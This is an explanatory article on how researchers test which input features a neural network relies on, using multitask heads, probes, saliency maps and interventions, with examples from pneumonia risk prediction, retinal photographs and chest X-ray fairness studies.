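# Multitask networks, saliency maps and feature visualisation: what they reveal about the inputs a model relies on

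## What does it mean for a model to rely on a feature?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into an output using hundreds to billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure fits these numbers to examples, but the finished network's output doesn't show which parts of the input produced it. Three ways researchers try to find out are multitask networks (one shared body with several outputs), saliency maps (heatmaps that score each part of an input) and feature visualisation (synthetic inputs that strongly excite a chosen part of the network). A medical project from the 1990s shows why they would want to know.

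### The asthma rule

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they compared eight kinds of model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. They used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 facts from the start of the stay, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11 percent of the patients died.

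One of the eight methods produced lists of if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give an example in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. A doctor can read such a rule and object to it. One plainly objectionable rule, learned from one of the project's datasets, put patients with a history of asthma at lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

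Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that hospitals knew this and usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If they are right, the pattern in the records was real but would still have been a terrible guide to who can stay at home, since patients at home get no intensive care. The database held only people who had been admitted to hospital, so a model could learn only the risk of dying with hospital care. Cooper and colleagues had spelled out the plan's assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, but this assumption fails for asthmatics.

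A rule is easy to delete, and so is the same pattern in logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted scores, where it appeared as a negative weight on asthma that was easy to spot and change. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. On the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02. The group still decided not to try the networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues reasoned that if the rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers risk, the networks "certainly" had too. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) wrote "probably" instead. Both statements were inferences from the shared data, with no reported test of the networks themselves.

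The group could have fixed the asthma problem by dropping that input or retraining without asthmatics, but it rejected the networks because they might have learned other bad patterns that nobody had noticed. Later work gave this worry some support. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data from the same 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original study had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that early and aggressive treatment explains these patterns too.

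### Where the pattern could hide

The network that Cooper and colleagues trained is small enough to describe whole. Its input is a list of 63 numbers between 0 and 1 (the 46 facts, 17 of which appear in two forms). These feed a layer, meaning a set of units that compute side by side. Each of the eight units in this layer multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the results and passes the sum through a smooth curve *s*:

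*h*ⱼ = *s*(*w*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + *w*ⱼ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ⱼ₆₃*x*₆₃)

The eight values of *h* are the network's representation of the patient. A final layer, the head, combines them into a single output, the predicted probability of death. Current networks have the same basic parts, but with many more layers and much longer representations, and some have several heads that share the earlier layers.

Training starts from weights that give poor answers. For each patient in the training set, the procedure compares the network's output with what happened (1 for death, 0 for survival) and calculates the gradient of the error, which is how fast the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Cooper and colleagues ran through their records 20,000 times, which took about a day on a workstation. The resulting network had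 roughly 600 weights.

No single one of the 600 weights gives the effect of asthma. Asthma enters through eight of them, and its effect on the prediction depends on where the other 62 inputs have already pushed each unit along its curve. It could lower the predicted risk for one patient and raise it for another, so a doctor who read through all the weights would find none to object to.

The same calculus can be applied to the inputs. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the output with respect to one input, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, measures how fast the output changes as that input changes slightly. Many saliency maps start from this gradient. In logistic regression, the gradient of the score is the input's weight. In a network, the gradient describes only small changes around one particular patient. This makes it less suited to a yes-or-no input such as asthma, because the gradient at "no" may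 be a poor guide to how the output would change if the input switched to "yes".

### Reliance as an intervention

The full switch gives a definition. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, while the rest of the input stays the same, would change the model's output. For asthma, run the same patient through the network twice and subtract:

*f*(patient with asthma = 1) − *f*(patient with asthma = 0)

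A negative difference means that the network has the dangerous pattern, at least for that patient. Finding it doesn't require understanding the network's weights, but someone first has to suspect that asthma is the feature to test.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define reliance for a whole population. They scramble one feature across people, so that it carries no information about the outcome, and divide the model's average error after scrambling by its average error before. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. This differs slightly from the quantity above, because a model's outputs can change without its accuracy getting worse. Fisher and colleagues also stress that two models can predict equally well while depending on very different information. That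 is a reason to prefer Caruana's "probably" to "certainly". The rules and the networks learned from the same kind of records, which makes a shared pattern likely but does not guarantee it.

The definition's condition that "the rest of the input stays the same" is difficult to meet when features depend on each other. One of the 46 facts in the pneumonia records is a count of the patient's other diseases, and asthma is among the ten that it covers. Switching asthma on while leaving the count at zero therefore describes a patient who cannot exist. The network still produces an output for this patient, but nothing in its training constrained that output. In simulations with a known right answer, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that linear models gave accurate importance scores however strongly the features were correlated, while random forests and neural networks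 could be very misleading. A finding about reliance is therefore only as good as the change made to the input, and readers should check what that change was.

### Encoded and used

A feature is encoded in a network if one can predict it from the network's internal activations, whether or not it affects the output. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to predict the feature from the frozen network's activations.

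Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran probes and interventions on the same network, which counts black shapes on a grid. The network cuts the picture into patches and carries a separate list of numbers for each patch through twelve layers. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing that patch's numbers with those from a picture with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, yet the same kind of swap could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network has already moved the information it uses out of the patches by the end, so the count that remains there is no longer used.

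A representation can also contain features that were never useful for the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. Probes still distinguished past from present tense with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to just over 60 percent.

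The gap between encoding and use persists in recent language models. In one of the four models it tested, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) often found relations between concepts that were easy to read out but only weakly controlled the model's words. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) looked at attention heads, which move information between words, and found almost no overlap between the heads that best encode a time horizon and those that use it.

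Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a probe establishes an association, which is not enough to support a claim about what would happen if something were changed. They are also stricter about vocabulary than many of their colleagues. In their view, a successful probe shows that a feature is decodable, but not yet that the model "represents" it.

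### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People who use it would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

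Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human approval should play no part in measuring faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would not need the explanation. The asthma rule supports the same conclusion, because "Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" would seem wrong to any doctor but accurately described the logistic regression. Doctors would have been happier with an explanation that left asthma out, but it would have hidden the danger.

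Faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare it with the explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers therefore depend on proxies that rest on different assumptions. One common proxy is to erase the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests in some cases, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

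### The model and the world

A perfectly faithful explanation of a model can still mislead a person who reads it as a medical claim. An explanation may correctly show that a model lowers its risk estimate for pneumonia patients with asthma, but this doesn't show how asthma itself affects them. According to the abstract of a talk at the AAAS session *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, their risk is lower only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

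Attribution methods divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features, and some by design give credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index. Body mass index got no credit from a method that changes features independently of each other, but it got some from a method that follows the correlations in the data, because it is correlated with features the model does use.

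Chen and colleagues think that each way suits different purposes. People refused a loan want to know what would change the bank's model, and in a test on real loan records the first way picked out much more effective changes. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the biology, and in a partly simulated test the second way recovered more of the true genes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over which way to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the first way for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object, for risk management, that it tests models on combinations of features that never occur. For the narrower question of what a model relies on, only the first way fits the definition, even though it tests the model on impossible patients.

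### What each tool can answer

If a network that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays is also trained to predict age and sex through separate output heads, it becomes a multitask network, like the most accurate pneumonia models. The added heads show what else can be predicted from the shared representation, which is evidence of what the network encodes rather than what its diagnosis relies on. A saliency map scores the pixels of one X-ray by their contribution to one output, so it is a claim about reliance, but only for that image. Feature visualisation doesn't require a patient's X-ray. It searches for the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit inside the network, which shows what the unit responds to but not whether the diagnosis depends on it.

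## What can extra outputs tell us about what a network has learned?

The pneumonia network described above becomes a multitask network when a developer adds a second head, for instance to estimate the patient's white blood cell count. The new head combines the same eight hidden values using its own weights. Everything below the heads is the network's shared body.

### How several heads shape one body

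Each head has its own error, or loss, and training reduces a weighted sum of them:

*L* = *L*ₘₐᵢₙ + *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + …

The developer chooses the numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, which set how much each extra task counts. The weights inside a head respond only to that head's loss, but the body responds to all the losses together. Take one extra head, let both heads compute plain weighted sums, and let each loss be half the squared error. The gradient at hidden value *h*ⱼ is then

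∂*L*/∂*h*ⱼ = (*ŷ* − *y*)*v*ⱼ + *w*₁(*ŷ*₁ − *y*₁)*u*ⱼ

Here *ŷ* − *y* is the main head's error for this patient, *ŷ*₁ − *y*₁ is the extra head's error, and *v*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ are the two heads' weights on the unit. Suppose the main prediction is 0.2 too low and *v*ⱼ is 0.5, while the extra prediction is 0.4 too low, *u*ⱼ is 1 and *w*₁ is 0.5. The main head contributes −0.1 and the extra head −0.2. Both push the unit's value upwards, and the total push is three times the main head's alone.

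In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana traces all the benefits of joint training to this sum. He also built small problems in which two tasks could each be solved in two ways, one of them common to both tasks. Networks that learned both tasks usually settled on the common solution. When he strongly biased the first task towards its other solution, the networks usually moved away from the common solution on the second task too, although networks trained on the second task alone favoured neither solution. An extra output can therefore change how a network solves its main task, even if nobody looks at that output.

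However, the heads don't have to use the same parts of the body. If *u*ⱼ is close to zero, the extra head barely uses unit *j*, and its error barely changes that unit's incoming weights during training. Caruana (1997) notes in *Multitask Learning* that some hidden units can specialise in one task while the other heads don't use them. A diagnostic network with an accurate age output might therefore keep age in units that its diagnosis head doesn't use, a possibility the next section examines.

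### Accuracy came first

Researchers first added outputs to improve the main prediction, and Caruana explicitly set aside the question of whether people could understand the result. In *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, Caruana and de Sa demonstrated this improvement on a toy problem. They drew two numbers, *A* and *B*, at random between −5 and 5 and trained a network to compute sigmoid(*A* + *B*). The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network received each number as a ten-digit binary code, so it had to learn both the decoding and the function from only 50 examples.

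The extra feature was sigmoid(*A* − *B*). It looks useless, because a sum and a difference of two such random numbers are uncorrelated:

Cov(*A* + *B*, *A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) − Var(*B*) = 0

The feature made no real difference as an extra input: the average error over 50 runs was 0.0648 without it and 0.0647 with it. As an extra output, it reduced the error to 0.0631, a statistically significant gain of less than 3 percent, even though it was used only during training. Caruana and de Sa attribute the gain to the fact that both functions require *A* and *B*, so the second target trained the body of the network further in decoding them. In further experiments, they supplied noisy copies of *A* and *B*. Copies with little noise helped more as inputs, but noisier ones helped more as outputs, because a network that depends on a noisy input passes the noise on to its output.

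This helped explain an earlier result on pneumonia. The patient records included 35 laboratory results that doctors usually get only after admitting someone, so they can't be used to decide whom to admit. Caruana made them extra outputs and kept 30 earlier measurements as inputs. With the extra outputs, the share who died among the 30 percent of patients the network ranked safest fell from 2.10 to 1.97 percent. For every 3,000 patients in that group, the network had wrongly ranked about four fewer as safe. The relative gains were larger among the safest 10 and 20 percent, but with only ten runs they were not statistically significant.

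Extra outputs might also help for reasons unrelated to the content of their targets, for instance by adding noise to the gradients or making the shared layers learn faster. Caruana tested this by shuffling the extra targets among the training cases, so that each patient received another patient's laboratory results. The benefit disappeared, both here and on two robot-vision problems, so it had come from the content of the targets.

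A mathematical account of the benefit is still at an early stage. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, study a network that learns from the noisy answers of another network with the same structure. For linear networks with fixed heads of equal size and a small learning rate, they derive

error with the extra task ÷ error without it = 1 − *ρ*² · *w*(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*)

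where *w* is the weight on the extra task and *ρ* is the correlation between the two heads' weights. If the heads read the hidden units in unrelated ways (*ρ* = 0), the extra task has no effect. If they read them identically, the error falls by at most 17 percent, at a weight of about 0.41. At a weight of 1 the gain is gone, and above 1 the extra task does harm. Nonlinear networks behave less neatly, but in the linear case at least, an extra output helps only to the extent that both heads use the same parts of the body.

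### Reading the extra outputs

Developers can also use an output added for accuracy to check what a network has learned. In one robot-vision problem, Caruana trained networks to steer along a simulated road. Networks trained only to steer often ignored lane markings, which take up little of the image and are sometimes absent. When he added eight outputs, including the position of the centre line, the steering error was 16 percent lower than that of the best single-task network. A developer can also compare the centre-line output with the true position on new images to see how well the network finds the line.

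This check applies to a network trained to find lane markings, so it can't show what a network would have learned from steering alone. To find that out, the developer has to train the extra head without letting its errors change the body, which makes the head a probe.

For an early driving system, described in *Using a Saliency Map for Active Spatial Selective Attention*, Baluja and Pomerleau added outputs that predicted the next image in a sequence from the hidden units. They blocked the prediction errors from reaching the layers below, so the hidden units held only what they had learned from the main task. The system then dimmed the parts of the next image that did not match the prediction and kept the rest. They called the result a saliency map, although it came from prediction rather than from the attribution methods that now go by that name.

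In one of their two test problems, the network had to track a cross that jumped around a grid among identical distracting crosses. When both training and testing included occasional distractors, the total error over 10,000 test images was 10,427 with the map and 150,078 without it. In the other problem, tracking a line, the map gave slightly worse results when there were no distractors. Baluja and Pomerleau later used the method for road following in *Using the Representation in a Neural Network's Hidden Layer* (1995) and for hand tracking and fault detection in *Dynamic Relevance* (1997).

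They also proposed the map as an answer to the complaint that nobody could interpret neural networks, since it would show which parts of the input were most important to a network. The method doesn't fully support this claim, because the map shows what one can predict from the hidden units, which concerns encoding rather than importance. A patch of scenery that never changes would score highly even if it had nothing to do with the task, since it is easy to predict whatever the hidden units contain.

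Caruana came closer to measuring use. He trained one network on 120 rules over six variables, with a separate output for each rule. Each rule had the form "if *A* is above one half, give *B*, otherwise give *C*". He measured how sensitive each output was to each of the 64 hidden units. The more variables two rules shared, the more their outputs depended on the same units, while outputs for rules with no shared variables tended to depend on different units. A developer could compare a diagnosis head and an age head in the same way to see whether they depend on the same units, though two heads can still take different information from one unit.

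### Age, sex and blood pressure from a photograph of the eye

Extra outputs can also reveal information in the data that people didn't know was there. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. About 48,000 came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and the rest from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. One multitask network predicted sex and smoking, and another predicted age, body mass index, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The researchers separated the yes-or-no targets from the numerical ones to keep the losses on similar scales, and averaged the predictions of ten trained copies to improve the results.

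They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. The table gives the UK Biobank results, except for HbA1c, which was available only in EyePACS. Sex and smoking are scored on the same ranking scale as the pneumonia models. The other rows give the average error, next to the error from guessing the average for everyone. The last three columns give the percentage of eye heatmaps in which doctors agreed that each feature was highlighted.

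| Predicted factor | Network | Guessing | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nothing specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 3.26 | 7.06 | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex (ranking score) | 0.97 | 0.50 | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Smoking (ranking score) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 11.35 | 14.57 | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | 6.42 | 7.83 | 29% | 5% | 97% |
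| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 1% | 6% | 99% |
| HbA1c (percentage points) | 1.39 | 1.67 | 78% | 32% | 46% |

The network predicted age and sex well, including for the EyePACS patients, where its average error for age was 3.42 years and its score for sex was again 0.97. Systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure readings, was harder to predict. The predictions rose with the true value up to about 150 and then levelled off, so the network was least informative about the patients with the most dangerous readings. For body mass index and HbA1c, it did only a little better than guessing.

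The accuracy figures show that a network can extract a good deal of information about age and sex from retinal photographs, but not where in the eye that information lies. To investigate this, Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps with soft attention, a technique in which a network learns how much weight to give each region of an image. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 heatmaps for each factor, shuffled together, and ticked the features that each heatmap highlighted. Nobody told them which factor a heatmap was for, so they could not tick vessels just because they expected vessels to matter for that factor.

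But Poplin and colleagues made the heatmaps with separate networks, training a smaller and less powerful one for each factor and using these only for the maps. Even if the small network for sex uses the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, the large multitask network may not. The blood pressure results give some reason to doubt that the two kinds of network use the same features. The multitask network explained 36 percent of the variation in systolic pressure and 32 percent in diastolic, using one shared representation, yet the heatmaps highlighted vessels 98 percent of the time for systolic pressure and 29 percent for diastolic. The large network may make the same distinction, but the difference could equally come from training the small ones separately. Even a faithful heatmap would show only a location, not what about the optic disc differs between men and women.

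The researchers also trained a model to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years. It scored 0.70 from the photographs alone, compared with 0.72 for five ordinary facts about the patient (age, sex, smoking, systolic pressure and body mass index) and 0.73 for the photographs and the five facts together. The photographs added little to the five facts, so the model may work by estimating age and the other factors from the eye. The other networks could predict those factors, but that shows only that the photographs contain the information, not that this model used it.

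### A random target as a control

Doctors who diagnose cancer under the microscope look at the cell nuclei, which tend to be crowded and irregular in tumours. Graziani, Otálora and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs Improves Generalization*, wanted a tumour detector to learn the same features. They added outputs that predicted the number of nuclei in an image, their average area and the contrast of the tissue's texture. Another output predicted which medical centre the image came from. They reversed the gradient from this output before it reached the network's body, so that training pushed the body to discard information that identified the centre.

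The best combination, the nuclei count with the reversed centre output, raised the detector's overall score from 0.79 to 0.824 on the same ranking scale as before. As a check, the researchers trained another detector with an extra output that had to predict random numbers, and it scored 0.819. They took its slightly lower and more variable score as confirmation that the medical targets were relevant. But random numbers, which contain no information about the images, still produced most of the improvement, whereas the gain disappeared in Caruana's shuffling test. Very little of the gain here can therefore safely be credited to what the network learned about nuclei.

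The extra outputs also did not make the network much more transparent. Simple probes fitted to the original detector, which had never been trained on nuclei, already explained 85 percent of the variation in the nuclei count. Training a count output jointly raised this to 88 percent. In the best-scoring detector, the count output did worse than guessing the average for every image (an R² of about −0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 matches the average). Graziani and colleagues remark that poor extra outputs do not matter as long as the main task benefits. That is reasonable for accuracy, but it means a doctor could not check the detector by reading its nuclei count. The body could still contain the count, since the head may have learned badly while several losses competed.

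### When two outputs fail together

Najjar, Alshbib and Dengel (2025), in *Can Multitask Learning Enhance Model Explainability?*, use extra outputs to explain individual mistakes. They work with satellite data, for which researchers often have additional information such as elevation or crop type. They train the network to predict this information rather than take it as input, then check whether the main output and the extra ones are wrong in the same places.

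Their first network estimates crop yields in Argentina, pixel by pixel, and also identifies the crop. Its yield estimates explained 82 percent of the variation, compared with 81 percent without the crop output and 77 percent when the network received the crop type as an input. As in Caruana and de Sa's toy problem, the extra information was more useful as an output than as an input. The pattern didn't hold in a second dataset, on identifying trees, where the trees' age helped as an input and hurt as an output.

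In two soybean fields that Najjar and colleagues examined closely, yield errors were generally larger at pixels where the network misclassified the crop. They conclude that misidentifying the crop harms the yield estimate. The network's body may represent the crop as wheat, and the yield head may then estimate a wheat yield. But a pixel at the edge of a field, half soybeans and half road, would be difficult for both heads even if neither used anything that the other needed. Both explanations predict the same error maps. Separating them would require changing only the crop information inside the network and checking whether the yield estimate changed, which the study did not do. Misclassified crops can't account for much of the total yield error in any case, because the network classified the crop correctly at more than 99 percent of pixels.

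The link was weaker still in a third dataset, where the network classified land cover across Europe and also predicted elevation, climate zone, season and weather. The correlation between land-cover errors and the errors of any extra output never exceeded 0.23, so no extra output's errors accounted for more than about 5 percent of the variation in land-cover errors. In some images, the land-cover and elevation predictions were both wrong along riverbanks and terrain edges, but Najjar and colleagues acknowledge that they saw such patterns in a limited number of samples.

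The tree network's mistakes had more structure. It predicted one of 15 tree genera and, through another head, one of nine broader forest types. When it got the genus wrong, the wrong genus usually still belonged to the predicted forest type. The two outputs are therefore usually consistent with the hierarchy, but this too could happen without one head depending on the features the other uses, because both were trained on labels that always follow the hierarchy.

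A farmer who knows a field contains soybeans has reason to distrust the network's yield estimate for a spot where it labels the crop as wheat. This is true whether the crop error caused a bad estimate or a blurred pixel caused both errors. But a developer who wants to repair the network needs to know the cause, because better crop labels would help in the first case but wouldn't fix the blur in the second.

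## Does the main answer use what the extra outputs can predict?

Two heads that depend on the same hidden units can still use different information from them. A network with only two hidden values, *h*₁ and *h*₂, is enough to show this.

### A sum and a difference

Suppose the main head computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ and an attribute head computes *h*₁ − *h*₂, where a positive result means "older" and a negative one means "younger". For a patient with hidden values (2, 1), the main answer is 3 and the attribute output is 1, which means "older". If the hidden values were (1, 2) instead, the attribute output would be −1, which means "younger", but the main answer would still be 3. The attribute head could therefore be right about every patient even though the main answer doesn't depend on the attribute output.

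Measuring how sensitive each head is to each unit would miss this, because both heads are equally sensitive to both units. What matters is how their weights line up. If the main head's weights are (*v*₁, *v*₂) and the attribute head's are (*u*₁, *u*₂), then moving the hidden values one step along the attribute head's weights changes the main answer by

*v*₁*u*₁ + *v*₂*u*₂

Here the sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. If the main head computed 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ instead, the sum would be 1, and the same change in the hidden values would lower the main answer from 5 to 4.

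Even if the result is zero, the main answer may still rely on the attribute. Suppose that ageing changes an X-ray in a way that raises *h*₁ and leaves *h*₂ alone, so that the same patient would have hidden values (1, 1) when young and (3, 1) when old. The attribute output then rises from 0 to 2, and the main answer from 2 to 4. Because reliance is defined by intervening on the input, this network relies on the signs of age in the image, although its two heads have unrelated weights. To find out whether a diagnosis relies on age, one therefore has to know how age changes the hidden values as well as how each head combines them.

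### Race and sex in chest X-rays

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways in which two tasks can be related, using coloured shapes as an example. In the first, colour depends on one feature and shape on another, so a network that has learned only the colour feature can't use it to predict shape. In the second, both tasks need both features but combine them differently, like the sum and the difference above. In the third, the two combinations are largely the same, so a network that solves one task has mostly solved the other. If the "shape" is a patient's race and the "colour" is a disease, only the third case is worrying.

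The common test is to fit a probe that predicts race from the features of a trained disease detector. If the probe fails, that suggests the features don't encode race. If it succeeds, the detector may still not use that information to detect disease, so Glocker and colleagues call success necessary but not sufficient evidence that the detector uses race.

They demonstrated the problem on 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients, a sample from the public dataset CheXpert. A probe on the disease detector scored between 0.78 and 0.80 for recognising White, Asian and Black patients on AUROC, the ranking scale used for the pneumonia models. A probe on a network trained only on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs, scored between 0.77 and 0.79. That network had never been trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to look for race in them. Even a probe on a network with random weights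 scored between 0.67 and 0.75. The probe's success on the disease detector is therefore very weak evidence about what the detector learned from disease training.

Glocker and colleagues then trained a multitask network with heads for disease, sex and race. Its disease scores stayed within about 0.01 of the original's, which might be because sex and race don't help with detecting disease, or because the original detector already encoded them. The researchers argue against the second explanation because a probe on the original should then have predicted sex and race about as well as the multitask heads did, but it scored 0.17 lower for race and 0.07 lower for sex. This shows that the original encoded both attributes less strongly, but it could still have used them, since a detector can depend on something it encodes imperfectly.

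Glocker and colleagues also inspected the representations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the original detector, the first direction separated healthy from diseased patients. There was no obvious pattern for sex or race, though younger patients clustered with the healthy ones. In the multitask network, the first direction mainly separated patients by sex, the second showed disease most clearly, and race was mostly in the third and fourth. They take this as a sign that the tasks share features but combine them differently.

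The separation was incomplete, because patients with no finding and patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) also differed significantly along the multitask network's first direction, which was dominated by sex. A disease head can also use every direction at once. Sex was not visible in the original network but became the largest source of variation after joint training, so these results describe a network that joint training had changed.

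The researchers resampled the test set to equalise age and disease rates across racial groups. This removed the differences in detecting "no finding" on CheXpert, but the detector still caught 72 percent of effusions in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients. Its effusion scores were also distributed differently for Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the detector used race, but they could not rule out weak links between race and its predictions, and errors in the training diagnoses could produce the same gap.

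The same inspection gave a less reassuring result for a foundation model, a large pretrained network whose representation other developers build on. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared sexes and racial groups along the three directions in the representation most related to disease. Ten of 12 comparisons showed significant differences, against four of 12 for the ordinary detector. Detectors built on the foundation model were also markedly worse at finding effusions in Black patients than in patients overall. The two findings are consistent with each other, but neither involved changing what the model encoded.

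### Turning the age head up and down

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) used the extra head to change how strongly a network encodes age. They began with networks trained to detect effusion in a public set of chest X-rays. A new head on the frozen networks estimated age with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained for age alone reached 6.4, so the effusion detectors encoded age, but weakly.

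Next they added an age head during training and multiplied its gradient by a number λ before it reached the shared body:

gradient for the body = gradient from effusion + λ × gradient from age

A positive λ trains the body to encode age more strongly. When λ is zero, the age head has no influence on the body, and a negative λ reverses the gradient, so training discourages the body from encoding age. Brown and colleagues trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, for a total of 125. They froze each network, fitted a fresh age head to measure how much age information remained, and excluded networks whose effusion score fell below 0.8.

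They then measured unfairness as the rate at which the detector's errors change with age. They fitted one curve to the chance of detection at each age among patients with effusion, and another to the chance of a false alarm at each age among patients without it. The unfairness score is the average steepness of the two curves. A score of 0.01 means that performance changes by roughly 10 percent per decade of life.

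If the detector uses age as a shortcut, networks that encode age more strongly should be less fair. On the original data, the rank correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.224 (*p* = 0.016). The sign is negative because a larger age error means less encoding. The researchers then repeated the experiment on a biased training set. They dropped many older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the average age gap between patients with and without effusion from about three years to 11.2. The correlation strengthened to −0.668. On a balanced set, where the two groups had matching age distributions, it was 0.116 and not significant.

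Networks that encoded age about equally well could differ greatly in fairness, and a developer could not have detected this by looking only at the age head. Among networks with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance changed by 1.6 percent per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47 percent per decade after training on the biased data.

Using another dataset, Brown and colleagues varied how strongly networks trained to detect an enlarged heart also encoded race. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.469. The correlation is positive this time because they measured encoding by the race head's score instead of its error. Some of the networks that encoded race less strongly were fairer than the original network and just as accurate.

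The result was less clear for acne, in a network that classifies skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. But the correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.177, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.075). The researchers conclude that shortcut learning does not appear to be the main cause, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the training data contained too few of them. However, −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that was taken as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and with about a hundred networks in each analysis, the two results are compatible with the same weak effect.

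Shortcut testing is much better evidence than a probe, because the researchers changed the encoding and observed the effect. But each value of λ produces a different network, so the conclusion applies to a way of training rather than to a single network. Brown and colleagues say the test detects whether a training setup has a shortcut, but doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is. The test is also designed to count only uses of age that affect fairness, so it would not count a use that made the network more accurate for everyone.

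How strongly a model encodes a demographic attribute can still be informative. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of chest X-ray models with different settings and methods. In the five combinations of task and attribute for which they report figures, models that encoded the attribute more strongly had larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82. On data from other hospitals, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the one that had looked fairest on the original data.

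These results can be reconciled with Brown's. Yang and colleagues compared models trained for the same task on the same hospital's data, where the link between the attribute and the disease was fixed. Brown and colleagues found that encoding stopped predicting unfairness when that link changed. Encoding can help a developer rank models trained on the same data, but a high encoding score for one model doesn't show that its answers depend on the attribute.

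### Removing an attribute from the representation

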